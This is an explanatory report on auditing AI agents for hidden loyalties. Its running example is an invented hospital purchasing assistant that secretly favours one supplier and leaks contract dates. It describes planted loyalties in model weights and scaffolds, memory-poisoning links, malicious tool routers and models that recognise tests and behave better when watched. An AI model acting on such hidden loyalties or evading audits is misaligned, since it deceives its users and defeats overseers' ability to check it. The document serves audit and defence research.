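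These figures count attempts and don't show how many assistants changed their recommendations. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behavior in its own assistant, Copilot, after adding protections. It advises customers to search links for words such as "remember" and "trusted source". If the researchers searched the same way, they would have missed prompts that used other words, as well as instructions hidden in a page's text.

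The company behind the button is an outside attacker when the user clicks, but once the instruction is in memory, it works like any other hidden preference in the scaffold. If supplier A put such a button in its online catalogue, one click by a ward manager could plant the note about A in the purchasing assistant's memory. The auditor should therefore read the saved memories of accounts that staff really use, as well as running tests from accounts with some history.

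### How did each case come to light?

| Case | What users didn't know | Who stood to gain | What exposed it | How long it ran | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | An instruction to ignore critical sources | Musk and Trump | Displayed reasoning and a readable prompt | A few days at most | xAI blamed one employee and removed the line |
| Grok, May 2025 | An instruction to give a set answer on South Africa | Unclear, but the answers echoed Musk's views | Replies to unrelated questions | Less than a day | xAI called the change unauthorized |
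| Grok 4, July 2025 | Searches for Musk's opinions | Musk, if anyone | Displayed searches | Up to six days | xAI called it an issue and changed the prompt |
| Routers, 2026 | Rewritten commands and stolen keys | Operators or others along the route | A planned test with planted keys | Unknown | None known |
| postmark-mcp, 2025 | A copy of every email | The tool's author | An automated scan of its code | About eight days before disclosure | The author deleted the package |
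| Summary buttons, 2026 | Requests to remember or favor a company | 31 companies | A review of links in email | Unknown | Microsoft added protections to Copilot |

Only the router study was a planned test of how live systems behaved. Koi and Microsoft also worked systematically, but they examined code and links, not what any assistant did with them. Users and reporters exposed the three Grok cases without a planned audit. In February and July they could read the model's reasoning, and in May the answers were obviously strange. The New York Times' planned test measured Grok's political slant but uncovered none of the three cases. No insider is known to have leaked any of the six cases.

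Counting cases understates what planned testing caught, because a single study found nine routers rewriting commands and 17 that led to the use of planted keys. Users could also spot Grok's strange replies in May more easily than hospital staff could spot a problem with the purchasing assistant. Grok's replies were public, so people could compare them within hours, while the purchasing assistant shows each ward manager a sentence or two in private, without the reasoning.

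These cases can't show how common undetected loyalties are, because the share of cases that gets exposed is unknown. The six known cases could be all there are, or they could be 1% of 600. Of the six, only the router study has a known number of systems tested, and even there the researchers could count only misconduct that their tests triggered. The known cases are also likely to be unusually easy to notice. If the purchasing assistant merely raised A's share of equivalent glove orders from 25% to 33%, there would be no strange replies, stolen key or extra recipient to give it away.

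## How likely is an audit to miss a loyalty that acts rarely or recognizes the test?

Like the routers that rewrote tool calls only under certain conditions, the purchasing assistant could pass an audit that never creates the right situation. Suppose it sends a hospital's contract end date to supplier A's sales desk, as in the invented log, but only for the users it steered in the earlier example, who are heads of purchasing with a glove contract due for renewal and no link to the press or a regulator. If one order in 700 meets all three conditions and the assistant sends the message in 70% of those, it leaks a date in one order in 1,000.

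### How many runs does a rare act take?

If each run has a probability *p* of showing the behavior and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1 in 1,000, an audit of 500 runs has a 39% chance of producing at least one leaked date. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 randomly chosen orders, or about 3/*p* runs in general. If 3,000 random orders contain no leak, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. But a hospital group that places 60,000 orders a year could still be leaking almost 60 dates annually.

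An auditor who can create the right conditions needs far fewer runs. A canary user who meets all three conditions would trigger the message in 70% of runs, so three runs would have a 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, chance of triggering it at least once. An auditor who doesn't know the conditions could send one order from each of the 32 canaries in the earlier factorial design. Four of those canaries meet the conditions, so the 32 orders have a 99% chance of triggering the message at least once. If the loyalty also depended on something the design left out, such as the size of the hospital, the orders might have no chance of triggering it.

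These figures apply only if the auditor recognizes the act, and a message containing a contract date does stand out. Suppose the assistant instead switched one order in 1,000 to A from an equivalent supplier. A's share would rise from 25% to 25.1%, and by the earlier formula the auditor would need nearly 3 million runs per arm to detect the change.

### A loyalty trained to stay hidden

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* shows how much an auditor's knowledge helps in practice. Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 artificial conversations. Some of the conversations showed the loyalty to a politician described earlier. The rest were near misses, in which the user was not extreme enough or supported someone else, and the model refused.

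The training worked about equally well at all three model sizes. In new conversations that met the condition, the loyalty activated about 70% of the time. It activated in at most 2.5% of conversations where the condition was absent and at most 1% of those about another politician. Training on near misses helped keep the loyalty this narrow. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained without them, it activated in 22% and 19% of these conversations, respectively, and most readily for politicians who resembled the intended one. An attacker who leaves out near misses therefore gives an auditor more activations to find.

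Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. They asked each model directly about its loyalty, wrote the start of its answer or its private planning notes for it to finish, had it continue plain text outside a conversation, and let it write the user's messages as well as its own. They ran ten prompts three times for each technique. The table shows the best result any single technique achieved on any of the three models.

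| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The activation condition, but not the politician | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the activation condition | 17% |
| 5 | Both | 33% |

The zero at level 3 is the most surprising, because the auditor knew exactly when the loyalty would activate. These techniques probably failed because they mostly ask about a loyalty instead of recreating the situation that triggers it. The loyalty also never activated at the first three levels in conversations with Petri, an automated auditor that should have done better because it holds whole conversations with a model. At level 3, Petri still had to guess the right politician.

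At level 5, people who read Petri's transcripts found loyal behavior in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three trained models. They also found it in 70% of conversations with the smallest model before its loyalty training. Even without that training, the model apparently went along with extreme requests. An auditor without this baseline would have ranked the untrained model as more likely to be loyal than any of the three trained ones.

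Wrong-principal controls guard against the same mistake. The researchers repeated the level 5 questions to the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names in place of the real principal's. They detected a loyalty in nine of 50 answers (18%) for the real principal and in two to four of 50 (4% to 8%) for each of the others, so the difference from any single alternative is weak evidence. The separate test conversations are more convincing, because the loyalty activated for other politicians at most once in 100 conversations.

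The low detection rates don't carry over directly to the purchasing assistant. They come from small chat models with a loyalty in their weights and no deployed scaffold, so there were no orders to count or tool calls to read. A purchasing audit relies on such evidence much more than on confessions. However, if the loyalty were in the scaffold's code rather than the model's weights, questioning the model would not reveal it.

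The study also suggests that the estimate of three runs may be too low. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on data in which loyalty examples made up only 3% to 12.5%. The loyalty activated in 56% to 65% of the prepared conversations, but Petri, with full knowledge of the loyalty, triggered it in only three of 20 conversations with one model and in none with the other two. An accurate description of the right user may therefore not be enough, because the loyalty can also depend on details of style missing from the description. If the right canary triggered the message in only 15% of runs, the auditor would have a 39% chance of seeing it in three runs and would need 19 runs for a 95% chance.

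The researchers suggest looking for an unknown loyalty by testing every combination of principal and condition, but they expect this to be too expensive. With 20 suppliers and 32 kinds of user, there are 640 combinations, which would take 12,800 conversations at 20 conversations per combination. The purchasing audit would need fewer because each order tests four suppliers at once.

The researchers had more success with the training data. They had another AI model rate 100 conversations from each data set. When loyalty examples made up 12.5% of the data, five of the seven worst-rated conversations were loyalty examples. When they made up 3%, one of the three worst-rated conversations was. These numbers are small, and the method can't detect a loyalty created by a hidden line in a system prompt, because that leaves no training data to inspect.

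### Searching without a suspect

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence about black-box methods. The researchers created 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors and trained not to admit to it. The behaviors included flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model without knowing its behavior, then made ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right.

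With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools raised this to 52–58%. All three were black-box and used a second model to write many varied prompts for the target. Tools that read or altered the target's internal state did worse overall, and one meant to make the target more honest cut the success rate to 22%.

Ten guesses is generous, and behaviors such as flattery show up in ordinary conversation, so a rare loyalty would probably be harder to find. Success also depended heavily on the target's training. For the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and then penalized for confessing, the success rate averaged 22% across tools. No tool beat ordinary chat on these models by more than about two percentage points.

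One of the 14 behaviors depended on the user's identity, as the invented leak does. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and normal feedback to everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. But when the investigator had the model write the user's next message, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed up this clue and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

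This is a promising way to discover an activation condition that nobody has guessed. However, it needs control over the raw text that the model receives, which a hospital's account with the purchasing assistant is unlikely to provide. It also works only if the model has learned the condition, so it can't find one that is in the routing code instead.

An investigator can also have the right evidence and misread it. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator summaries of conversations in which one model became more and more enthusiastic. This was the model's hidden behavior, but the investigator mistook it for a tendency to please the user.

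### Thirty false alarms for three leaks

Suppose the auditor completes 3,000 random runs and three of them contain a leaked contract date. An AI model reads all the logs, catches all three leaks and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. That adds about 30 flags on runs without a leak, so only about one flag in 11 will be real.

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, use Bayes' rule to describe this problem. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If π is the share of runs that contain the behavior, then

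precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases the reader flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of innocent cases it flags. In the example, TPR is 1, FPR is 0.01 and π is 0.001, so precision is about 9%. If half the runs contained a leak, the same reader would have a precision of 99%. A reader that does very well in a balanced test can therefore be nearly useless for finding rare events.

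Real readers make many more mistakes than the hypothetical one here. Srivastav and colleagues defined ten kinds of hidden intention, including undisclosed promotion of a company's products, and built a test set of 4,000 prompts and answers. Half of the answers openly displayed one of these intentions. AI judges read all the answers, with either a description of the intention to look for or only a general instruction to look for manipulation. The last column of the table applies the false-alarm rates of judges without a description to the innocent runs in the purchasing audit.

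| Judge | False alarms, with description | Misses, with description | False alarms, without | Misses, without | Innocent runs flagged in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% | about 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% | about 300 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% | about 570 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% | about 1,980 |

These judges are all older than today's best models. But without a description, GPT-5.4 missed more cases than the much older GPT-4.1, though it raised fewer false alarms. Even when the judges were given all ten descriptions at once, o3 missed a third of the cases.

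The researchers consider their test a best case because each answer was a single message that openly displayed the behavior. That is fair for text, but an agent's log contains more concrete evidence. A simple program can list every message to a supplier that contains a contract date, with hardly any false alarms. But this works only because the auditor already knows to look for contract dates, and the program would miss a leaked budget.

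The auditor can also repeat each flagged request from the same account. If the leak recurs 70% of the time and false alarms are random, one repeat will leave about two of the three real cases and usually none of the 30 false ones. Some false alarms will recur because a judge may flag the same harmless phrase every time, so a person should read whatever remains. Even without the repeats, a person could read all 33 short logs in a day, but the 600 false alarms from a year's 60,000 orders would be much more work.

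### Situations nobody tested

The estimate of 3,000 runs assumes that the test orders resemble the assistant's real work. If the assistant leaks dates only when staff renew contracts, an audit that tests only routine glove orders will miss the loyalty, no matter how many orders it tests.

*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeAudit, a method for estimating how much existing safety tests for agents leave out. A model wrote rules to prevent the unsafe cases in a test suite, and the researchers gave the agent a short list of these rules. They then tested the agent on 500 new cases for each environment, such as email or travel booking. To write these cases, a model listed sequences of tool calls that could go wrong, then varied the users and circumstances. If the agent acted unsafely despite the rules, the researchers counted the case as one the original suite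 had not covered.

Across three test suites, 12 environments and three older models, an average of about 31% of the new cases were left uncovered. In one such case, the agent replied to the correct invoice but took the payment link from a different email. With GPT-5 as the agent, the rate was only 7% to 13% in the five environments tested, apparently because it applied the rules to situations they didn't mention. The rate therefore depends on the agent as well as on the gaps in the test suite.

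Chen and colleagues tested for unsafe actions rather than loyalties, but the purchasing auditor could generate test cases the same way. A model could list everything the assistant does, such as handling renewals, returns and complaints and registering new suppliers, and write tasks for each. In the study, more test cases exposed more uncovered failures until the rate leveled off. The list could still have been incomplete, because the model that wrote the cases may have missed the situation that matters.

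### Volkswagen and Uber

An audit can create the right situation and still find nothing if the system behaves well whenever it detects an inspection. Volkswagen and Uber both used software that did this before language models could run as agents.

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars to detect official emissions tests. The software checked signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and turned the emission controls fully on when they matched a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had already found large differences between test and road emissions by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

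The New York Times reported in March 2017 that Uber had used a program called Greyball to avoid officials in places where its service faced restrictions. Uber's staff looked for people who repeatedly opened and closed the app near government offices, for payment cards linked to police credit unions, and for the cheap phones that officials might buy for undercover work. The app could then show these officials nonexistent cars on the map, or no cars at all. An inspector whose ride never arrived could mistake Greyball for an ordinary shortage of drivers. Current and former employees revealed the program.

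The purchasing assistant could recognize that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's software did, or recognize who is testing it, as Uber's did. Either the scaffold's code or the model could do this.

### Recognition by the scaffold's code

Like Greyball, the scaffold's code can use information that the model never receives, such as an account's creation date, payment method, IP address, and number of orders per hour. A routing rule could send suspected audit accounts to a copy of the assistant that lacks the instruction to favor A. That copy would be neutral, so its reasoning would look normal, with nothing concealed, and comparing it with the bare model would show no preference for A.

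The auditor can look for such a rule by sending the same requests over the same period from two accounts, one easily identified as an inspector's by its auditing-firm email address and the other belonging to an ordinary employee. The West Virginia researchers in effect made a similar comparison between emissions on the road and in the laboratory. If supplier A gets 25% of orders from the inspector's account and 33% from the employee's, about 500 runs from each account would usually detect the difference. But if the code recognizes both as test accounts, the test will show no gap.

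### Recognition by the model

A model has to infer from its input whether it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before release, argues in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that tracking agents in real use is increasingly important because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated.

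A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic examined its models' internal state during automated audits to find cases where suspicion had shaped a choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how those choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the tests made the model look better or worse than it is.

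*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that tests can make models look worse. All six OpenAI models studied heeded warnings less often in a safety test than in similar real tasks, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The real tasks came from anonymized records of the coding agent Codex, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test cases and in 5% to 24% of real ones.

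The model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, but 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task, perhaps because a warning can look like such an instruction. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment to check whether the effect was causal. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched the real tasks, so the sizes of the gaps are less certain than this experimental result.

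A model might take four identical glove offers as a test of fairness and spread its orders evenly, even if it usually favors A. It might instead take them as a test of obedience and follow a line about preferred partners more strictly than usual. The auditor should therefore mix such tasks with ordinary ones and never mention treating suppliers equally in the request. A bare model with two plain tools may also find its setup less realistic and suspect a test more often than the finished assistant, which could create a gap between the two arms even if neither has a hidden loyalty.

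Researchers are studying whether AI systems could deliberately deceive auditors. The possibility is serious enough that auditors should not rely on a clean result alone.

### Making a test resemble real work

Realistic accounts make a test harder for both the code and the model to recognize. Greyball shows that the phone, payment card and location have to be realistic, as well as the words. Accounts also have to become more realistic as models get better at spotting tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem, and Infobae reports the company's warning that each generation of models more easily notices artificial data, inconsistent tool results and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a certain behavior. Canaries that convinced last year's model may not convince this year's. Rebuilding them takes time, and auditors sometimes have to place real orders with real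 suppliers to make the accounts convincing.

Unannounced tests stop the software company from cleaning up the assistant before an inspection. The hospitals could negotiate the right to test at any time and keep the dates secret. The auditor also has to spread the test orders out, because 3,000 in one weekend would reveal the audit to anyone who looked at the traffic. At 20 orders a day, 3,000 would take 150 days. The company will probably have updated the assistant several times by then, so the results would describe a mixture of versions.

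With the consent of the hospitals and staff, the auditor resends past requests to the assistant, which avoids the need to invent tasks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a similar method that OpenAI uses on new models. OpenAI takes real conversations with identifying details removed, keeps the beginning of each one and simulates the rest with the new model. It acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get such conversations because they are private. The hospitals have an advantage here because the requests came from their own staff.

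However, removing names and job titles to protect staff may also remove the activation condition. An order from an anonymous user at an unnamed hospital would never trigger a loyalty to A that depends on the user being a head of purchasing. Keeping those details requires more explicit consent and better data protection. Replayed tasks can also seem artificial if an old request mentions a delivery date that has passed, or if simulated tools return inconsistent results. Random past requests meet the condition no more often than new ones, so the auditor would still need about 3,000 of them unless they had a reason to select particular users or contracts.

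The auditor can also read the logs of orders that staff have already placed. These orders weren't tests, so neither the code nor the model could have recognized them as tests. A year of such logs would contain about 60 dates leaked by the invented assistant, if the logs include the messages and nobody has edited them. But the auditor can't choose who placed those orders or randomize the offers, so past logs are much better for finding a suspicious message than for proving a small preference among equivalent suppliers.

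## What access does each technique need, and who can get it?

The software company owns the logs of past orders and may not want to share them. Many of the tests described so far depend on this kind of cooperation, sometimes from the same company that has arranged to favor supplier A. Others need only an ordinary account.

### A ladder of access

An auditor's access to the purchasing assistant can range from what every ward manager has to what only a few developers have:

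1. One ordinary account. The auditor can send requests and see the answers and orders.
2. Many accounts. The auditor can vary who seems to be asking, if the hospitals agree to add invented staff.
3. The official API to the same model. Anyone can usually buy this from the developer, but the auditor has to know which model to ask for.
4. Visible tool calls. The auditor can see which tools the assistant used and, ideally, their arguments and results.
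5. Tool-side and network records. The auditor can see what the tools did next, if the marketplace or the operator of its network agrees.
6. Full logs. The auditor can read everything the software company stored about each task, including routing decisions, retries and approvals.
7. A staging copy. The auditor can remove parts of the scaffold and repeat the same tasks.
8. Hidden prompts and code. The auditor can read the scaffold itself and perhaps its edit history.

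The order is only approximate. A hospital whose contract covers logs might get them easily but never see the marketplace's records. Higher levels of access don't replace lower ones. Someone who has read all the code still needs an ordinary account to check that the assistant the hospitals use behaves as they would expect from the code.

The table gives the least access each technique needs. The last column gives an example of what the technique can miss even with the additional access.

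| Technique | Minimum access | What more access adds | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the agent with its bare model | One account, the model's name and the official API | A staging copy shows which part causes the gap | A preference that both systems share |
| Swapping suppliers' names | One account and control over the offers | Control over internal supplier numbers shows whether the names or the code matter | A beneficiary the auditor didn't test |
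| Asking for a comparison table | One account | Suppliers' own price lists expose wrong prices in the table | Favoritism among equal offers |
| Canary users | Several accounts with controlled details | Routing code shows which details it checks | A condition in the model's weights that nobody varied |
| Planted secrets | One account that can hold invented data | Network records may show where the data went | Data that leaves by an unrecorded route and that nobody visibly uses |
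| Reading tool calls | Tool names, arguments and results | Stored reasoning suggests further tests | Anything a tool does after the call |
| Matching tool-side and network records | Records from the tool's provider or a network operator | The tool's code shows where it sends data | Entries that the record's keeper removed |
| Removing parts of the scaffold | A staging copy | The text of a removed part may show how it favors A | A preference present only in the public version |
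| Reading prompts and code | The files themselves | Edit history shows who added a line and when | A loyalty in the model's weights |

A ward manager can run part of the swap test by pasting two offers into the chat, swapping the suppliers' names and asking which to buy. This tests the model and the system prompt but not the search tool, where the preference may be. Including the search tool requires a test catalogue, which only the marketplace can provide.

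### Why outsiders rarely get the true bare model

An outsider often can't tell exactly which model to use as the reference, because providers don't generally reveal which checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) produced an answer. Wang and colleagues had to match each chatbot to an API using documentation and the model names shown on the websites. A company may also test a new version on some of its users without telling them.

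The software company may use a model that nobody else can buy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI developers maintain private versions for particular customers and sometimes transfer custom weights to a data center that the customer controls. Suppose the developer further trained the assistant's model on the hospitals' old orders, 40% of which went to A. The model could learn to prefer A without anyone planning it. If the public model chose A in 25% of orders, the private one in 32% and the finished assistant in 33%, an outsider comparing the assistant with the public model would find a gap of 8 points and suspect the scaffold, which added only one. To test the private model by itself, the auditor would need to use the software company's API account.

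Routing causes a similar problem. Suppose the assistant sends 70% of orders to a cheap model that picks A 20% of the time, and the other 30% to a larger model that picks A 40% of the time. Overall, A gets 26% of the orders. An auditor who knew only about the cheap model would find a gap of 6 points, even if the routing code looked only at the length of the request.

The chatbot studies found that copying a product's settings into the API doesn't reliably reproduce the product. An outsider therefore does better with swaps and canary users, which don't need a reference model.

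### What audits of models and applications both miss

In April 2025, Neumann and Singh argued in *Caught in the Cascade* that auditors mostly examine either the model or the finished application. Memory, system prompts, knowledge bases and safety filters sit between the two, and they change what the model reads and what the user sees.

Their example is a mental health chatbot. When a user writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", the memory adds earlier messages about deadlines and late nights. The counseling guidelines then lead the chatbot to treat the problem as work-related, and the safety filter escalates it as possible burnout. Auditing the model would show that it can recognize distress, and auditing the application would show the final response, but neither would explain how a passing remark became a serious workplace case.

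The explanation is hard to reconstruct because each company sees only its own part. The hospital's assistant could favor A without anyone intending it. Suppose the software company's prompt specifies suppliers with reliable delivery, and the marketplace's code measures reliability by the number of completed orders. A would come first because it is the largest supplier, and each company would find nothing wrong with its own work.

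The paper sets out a position and reports no measurements. Its claim that these layers can change behavior in ways that neither kind of audit can detect is too strong, since a test of the whole agent covers every layer. Neumann and Singh come close to accepting this in a follow-up, *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), where they write that examining the whole application arguably avoids the problem of following every link but leaves the auditor without an explanation. They also point out that publishing a model's weights doesn't provide access to the software around it.

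### Does an auditor need to look inside?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to see more than inputs and outputs. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so testing can miss rare failures and hidden triggers. With black-box access alone, an auditor can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A company that knows the tests can fix the tested cases and leave the underlying flaw. Even when a black-box test finds a problem, it gives the auditor little information about how to fix it.

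Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deeper access. White-box access means full access to a model, including its weights and internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers information about how people built and deployed the system, such as code, documents and training data. For the purchasing assistant, outside-the-box access is probably more useful, because it can cover the scaffold. It may also be easier to get, since even the software company doesn't have the weights if the developer keeps its model closed.

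White-box evidence can sometimes show that a model lacks a bias. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter conservative and liberal users differently. If nothing in its internal activity distinguishes the two groups, it probably doesn't flatter them differently. This reasoning is harder to apply to supplier A, because the assistant has to tell the suppliers apart to order from the right one.

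Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access, mainly because it lets them test the specific system that people use. The same training data or method can produce models that behave differently, so knowing how a company built its system isn't enough to establish what it does. Black-box tests are also relatively cheap, don't expose trade secrets, and still work after a redesign. The glove test, for example, can stay the same if the software company changes models.

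The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions and that auditors often need further information, but they consider access to everything behind a system often unnecessary. They also say that human recruiters can hide their preferences from an audit, whereas an AI system's black-box results are guaranteed to match its behavior in practice. Volkswagen's emissions software is a counterexample, because it behaved differently when it detected a test.

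Experiments give mixed evidence on how much deeper access helps. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, cite one in which teams searched a model for a planted goal. Teams with the weights and training data found it, but the team that could only query the model did not. In the AuditBench experiments, however, the best tools were black-box. In both studies, the behavior was hidden in a model's weights, so neither shows how much access helps when a hidden preference is in an agent's scaffold.

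Outsiders can often start black-box testing without the company's permission, which is another advantage when the company is under suspicion. But companies have their own reasons to prefer black-box testing. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways than source code access to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

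Concerns about trade secrets don't rule out deeper access. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work at the company's offices, or run analyses through a restricted interface that prevents them from copying the model. The software company could similarly let an auditor read its prompts and code on a company computer, under a confidentiality agreement.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. The levels differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor must trust the company. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

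| Level | Typical length | Access | Estimated cost | Ability to detect deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Can't detect intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some access to the models' internals, internal documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Finds negligence but can miss long-running concealment |
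| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Finds most concealment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Aims to detect deliberate deception even by a well-funded company |

In January 2026, the researchers considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They hoped for AAL-2 by the middle of the year and thought the other two might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. Some of the co-authors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, so they have experience with auditing but also stand to benefit from more of it.

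Because a hidden principal always involves concealment, the lower levels may be too weak, depending on who is concealing the influence. If one employee added a line favoring supplier A, the software company's managers might help the auditor find it, and an audit like AAL-2 could be enough. If the managers themselves took a commission, the auditor would be getting documents and interviews from people with something to hide.

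The framework fits the hospitals' problem only loosely. It covers large developers, not the firms that build products on their models. Its four risk categories are intentional misuse, unintended system behavior, information security, and harm that emerges as people interact with AI, such as addiction. A loyalty planted by an intruder would probably count as a security failure, but one the developer planted deliberately doesn't fit neatly into any category.

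The hospitals can still use Brundage and colleagues' advice that an audit's conclusions should state the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and safety settings, and should lapse when those conditions change significantly. A clean result for the purchasing assistant should specify the model, system prompt, tools and routing rules the auditor tested. If the software company replaces the search tool a week later, the hospitals should no longer rely on that result.

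### What customers can write into a contract

The hospitals have the most bargaining power before they sign. They can ask the software company to name every model and relay it uses, announce changes, export logs that include arguments and results, allow test users, and provide a staging copy. They should also ask it to secure similar rights from the marketplace, because the software company can't share another firm's records without permission. A small hospital may not get all of this, and a large developer is unlikely to open its model for one customer.

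The contract can also specify what happens if the company refuses access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds information without a good reason, as financial auditing standards allow. For the hospitals, this could mean the right to end the contract without proving that anyone favored A.

Cen and Alur compare a test's null hypothesis to a legal presumption, since whoever wants to overturn it has to bring the evidence. The tests so far presume that the assistant is honest. A contract could reverse this and require the software company to show that the assistant gives A less than 5 points more than the bare model does. If both actually choose A in 25% of orders, the company would need about

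n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.05² ≈ 930

runs per arm for an 80% chance of showing this. The constant 1.645 belongs to a one-sided test at the 5% level, which fits because only an advantage for A matters here. A small audit would then count against the company, since too few runs can't rule out a large advantage.

Government buyers can make such terms a condition of sale for many agencies at once. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public procurement, with especially strong requirements for uses such as health and defense. A public hospital system could do the same for AI assistants that handle its purchasing.

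### What the law requires

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using automated hiring tools that haven't had an independent bias audit within the past year. Cen and Alur explain that the auditor has to compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, normally using records of past decisions. The employer is responsible for the audit, even if another firm built the tool. But the required comparison would not reveal that a tool secretly favored applicants from one recruitment agency. To detect similar favoritism in software used for purchasing, a law would need to require comparisons between suppliers.

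Illinois has gone further than other US states in auditing developers. In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Annual independent audits begin a year later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) describes the law as very similar to those of California and New York apart from the audits. The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and covered models are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Cooley, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

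These audits will check whether a developer complies with the law, including its published plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results. The small software company behind the purchasing assistant would fall well outside the law, and a preference for one glove supplier isn't a catastrophic risk. An audit might cover a secret loyalty in a large developer's model, but probably only if the developer's plan treated it as a catastrophic risk.

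In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines, and gives some researchers special access to data. An assistant that serves a single group of hospitals isn't such a platform. The audits check compliance with the act's obligations, which might cover some undisclosed promotion, but they aren't a search for hidden principals. The data a platform gives researchers also may not match what users see, and Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study of Meta's and TikTok's research data as evidence of this.

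### Six companies and their auditors

Six US companies are due to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, to monitor the safety of their models. The White House announced the date after meeting with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The commitment comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed in September, under which the auditors assess whether each company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work. The accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

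The accord covers the companies' own models, not agents that other firms build with them. It includes alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so an auditor could in principle look for a secret loyalty. But the areas it names are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended access to technical systems. It also promises confidence that the technology is "operating as intended", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but a model with a loyalty that its developer planted on purpose would meet that standard.

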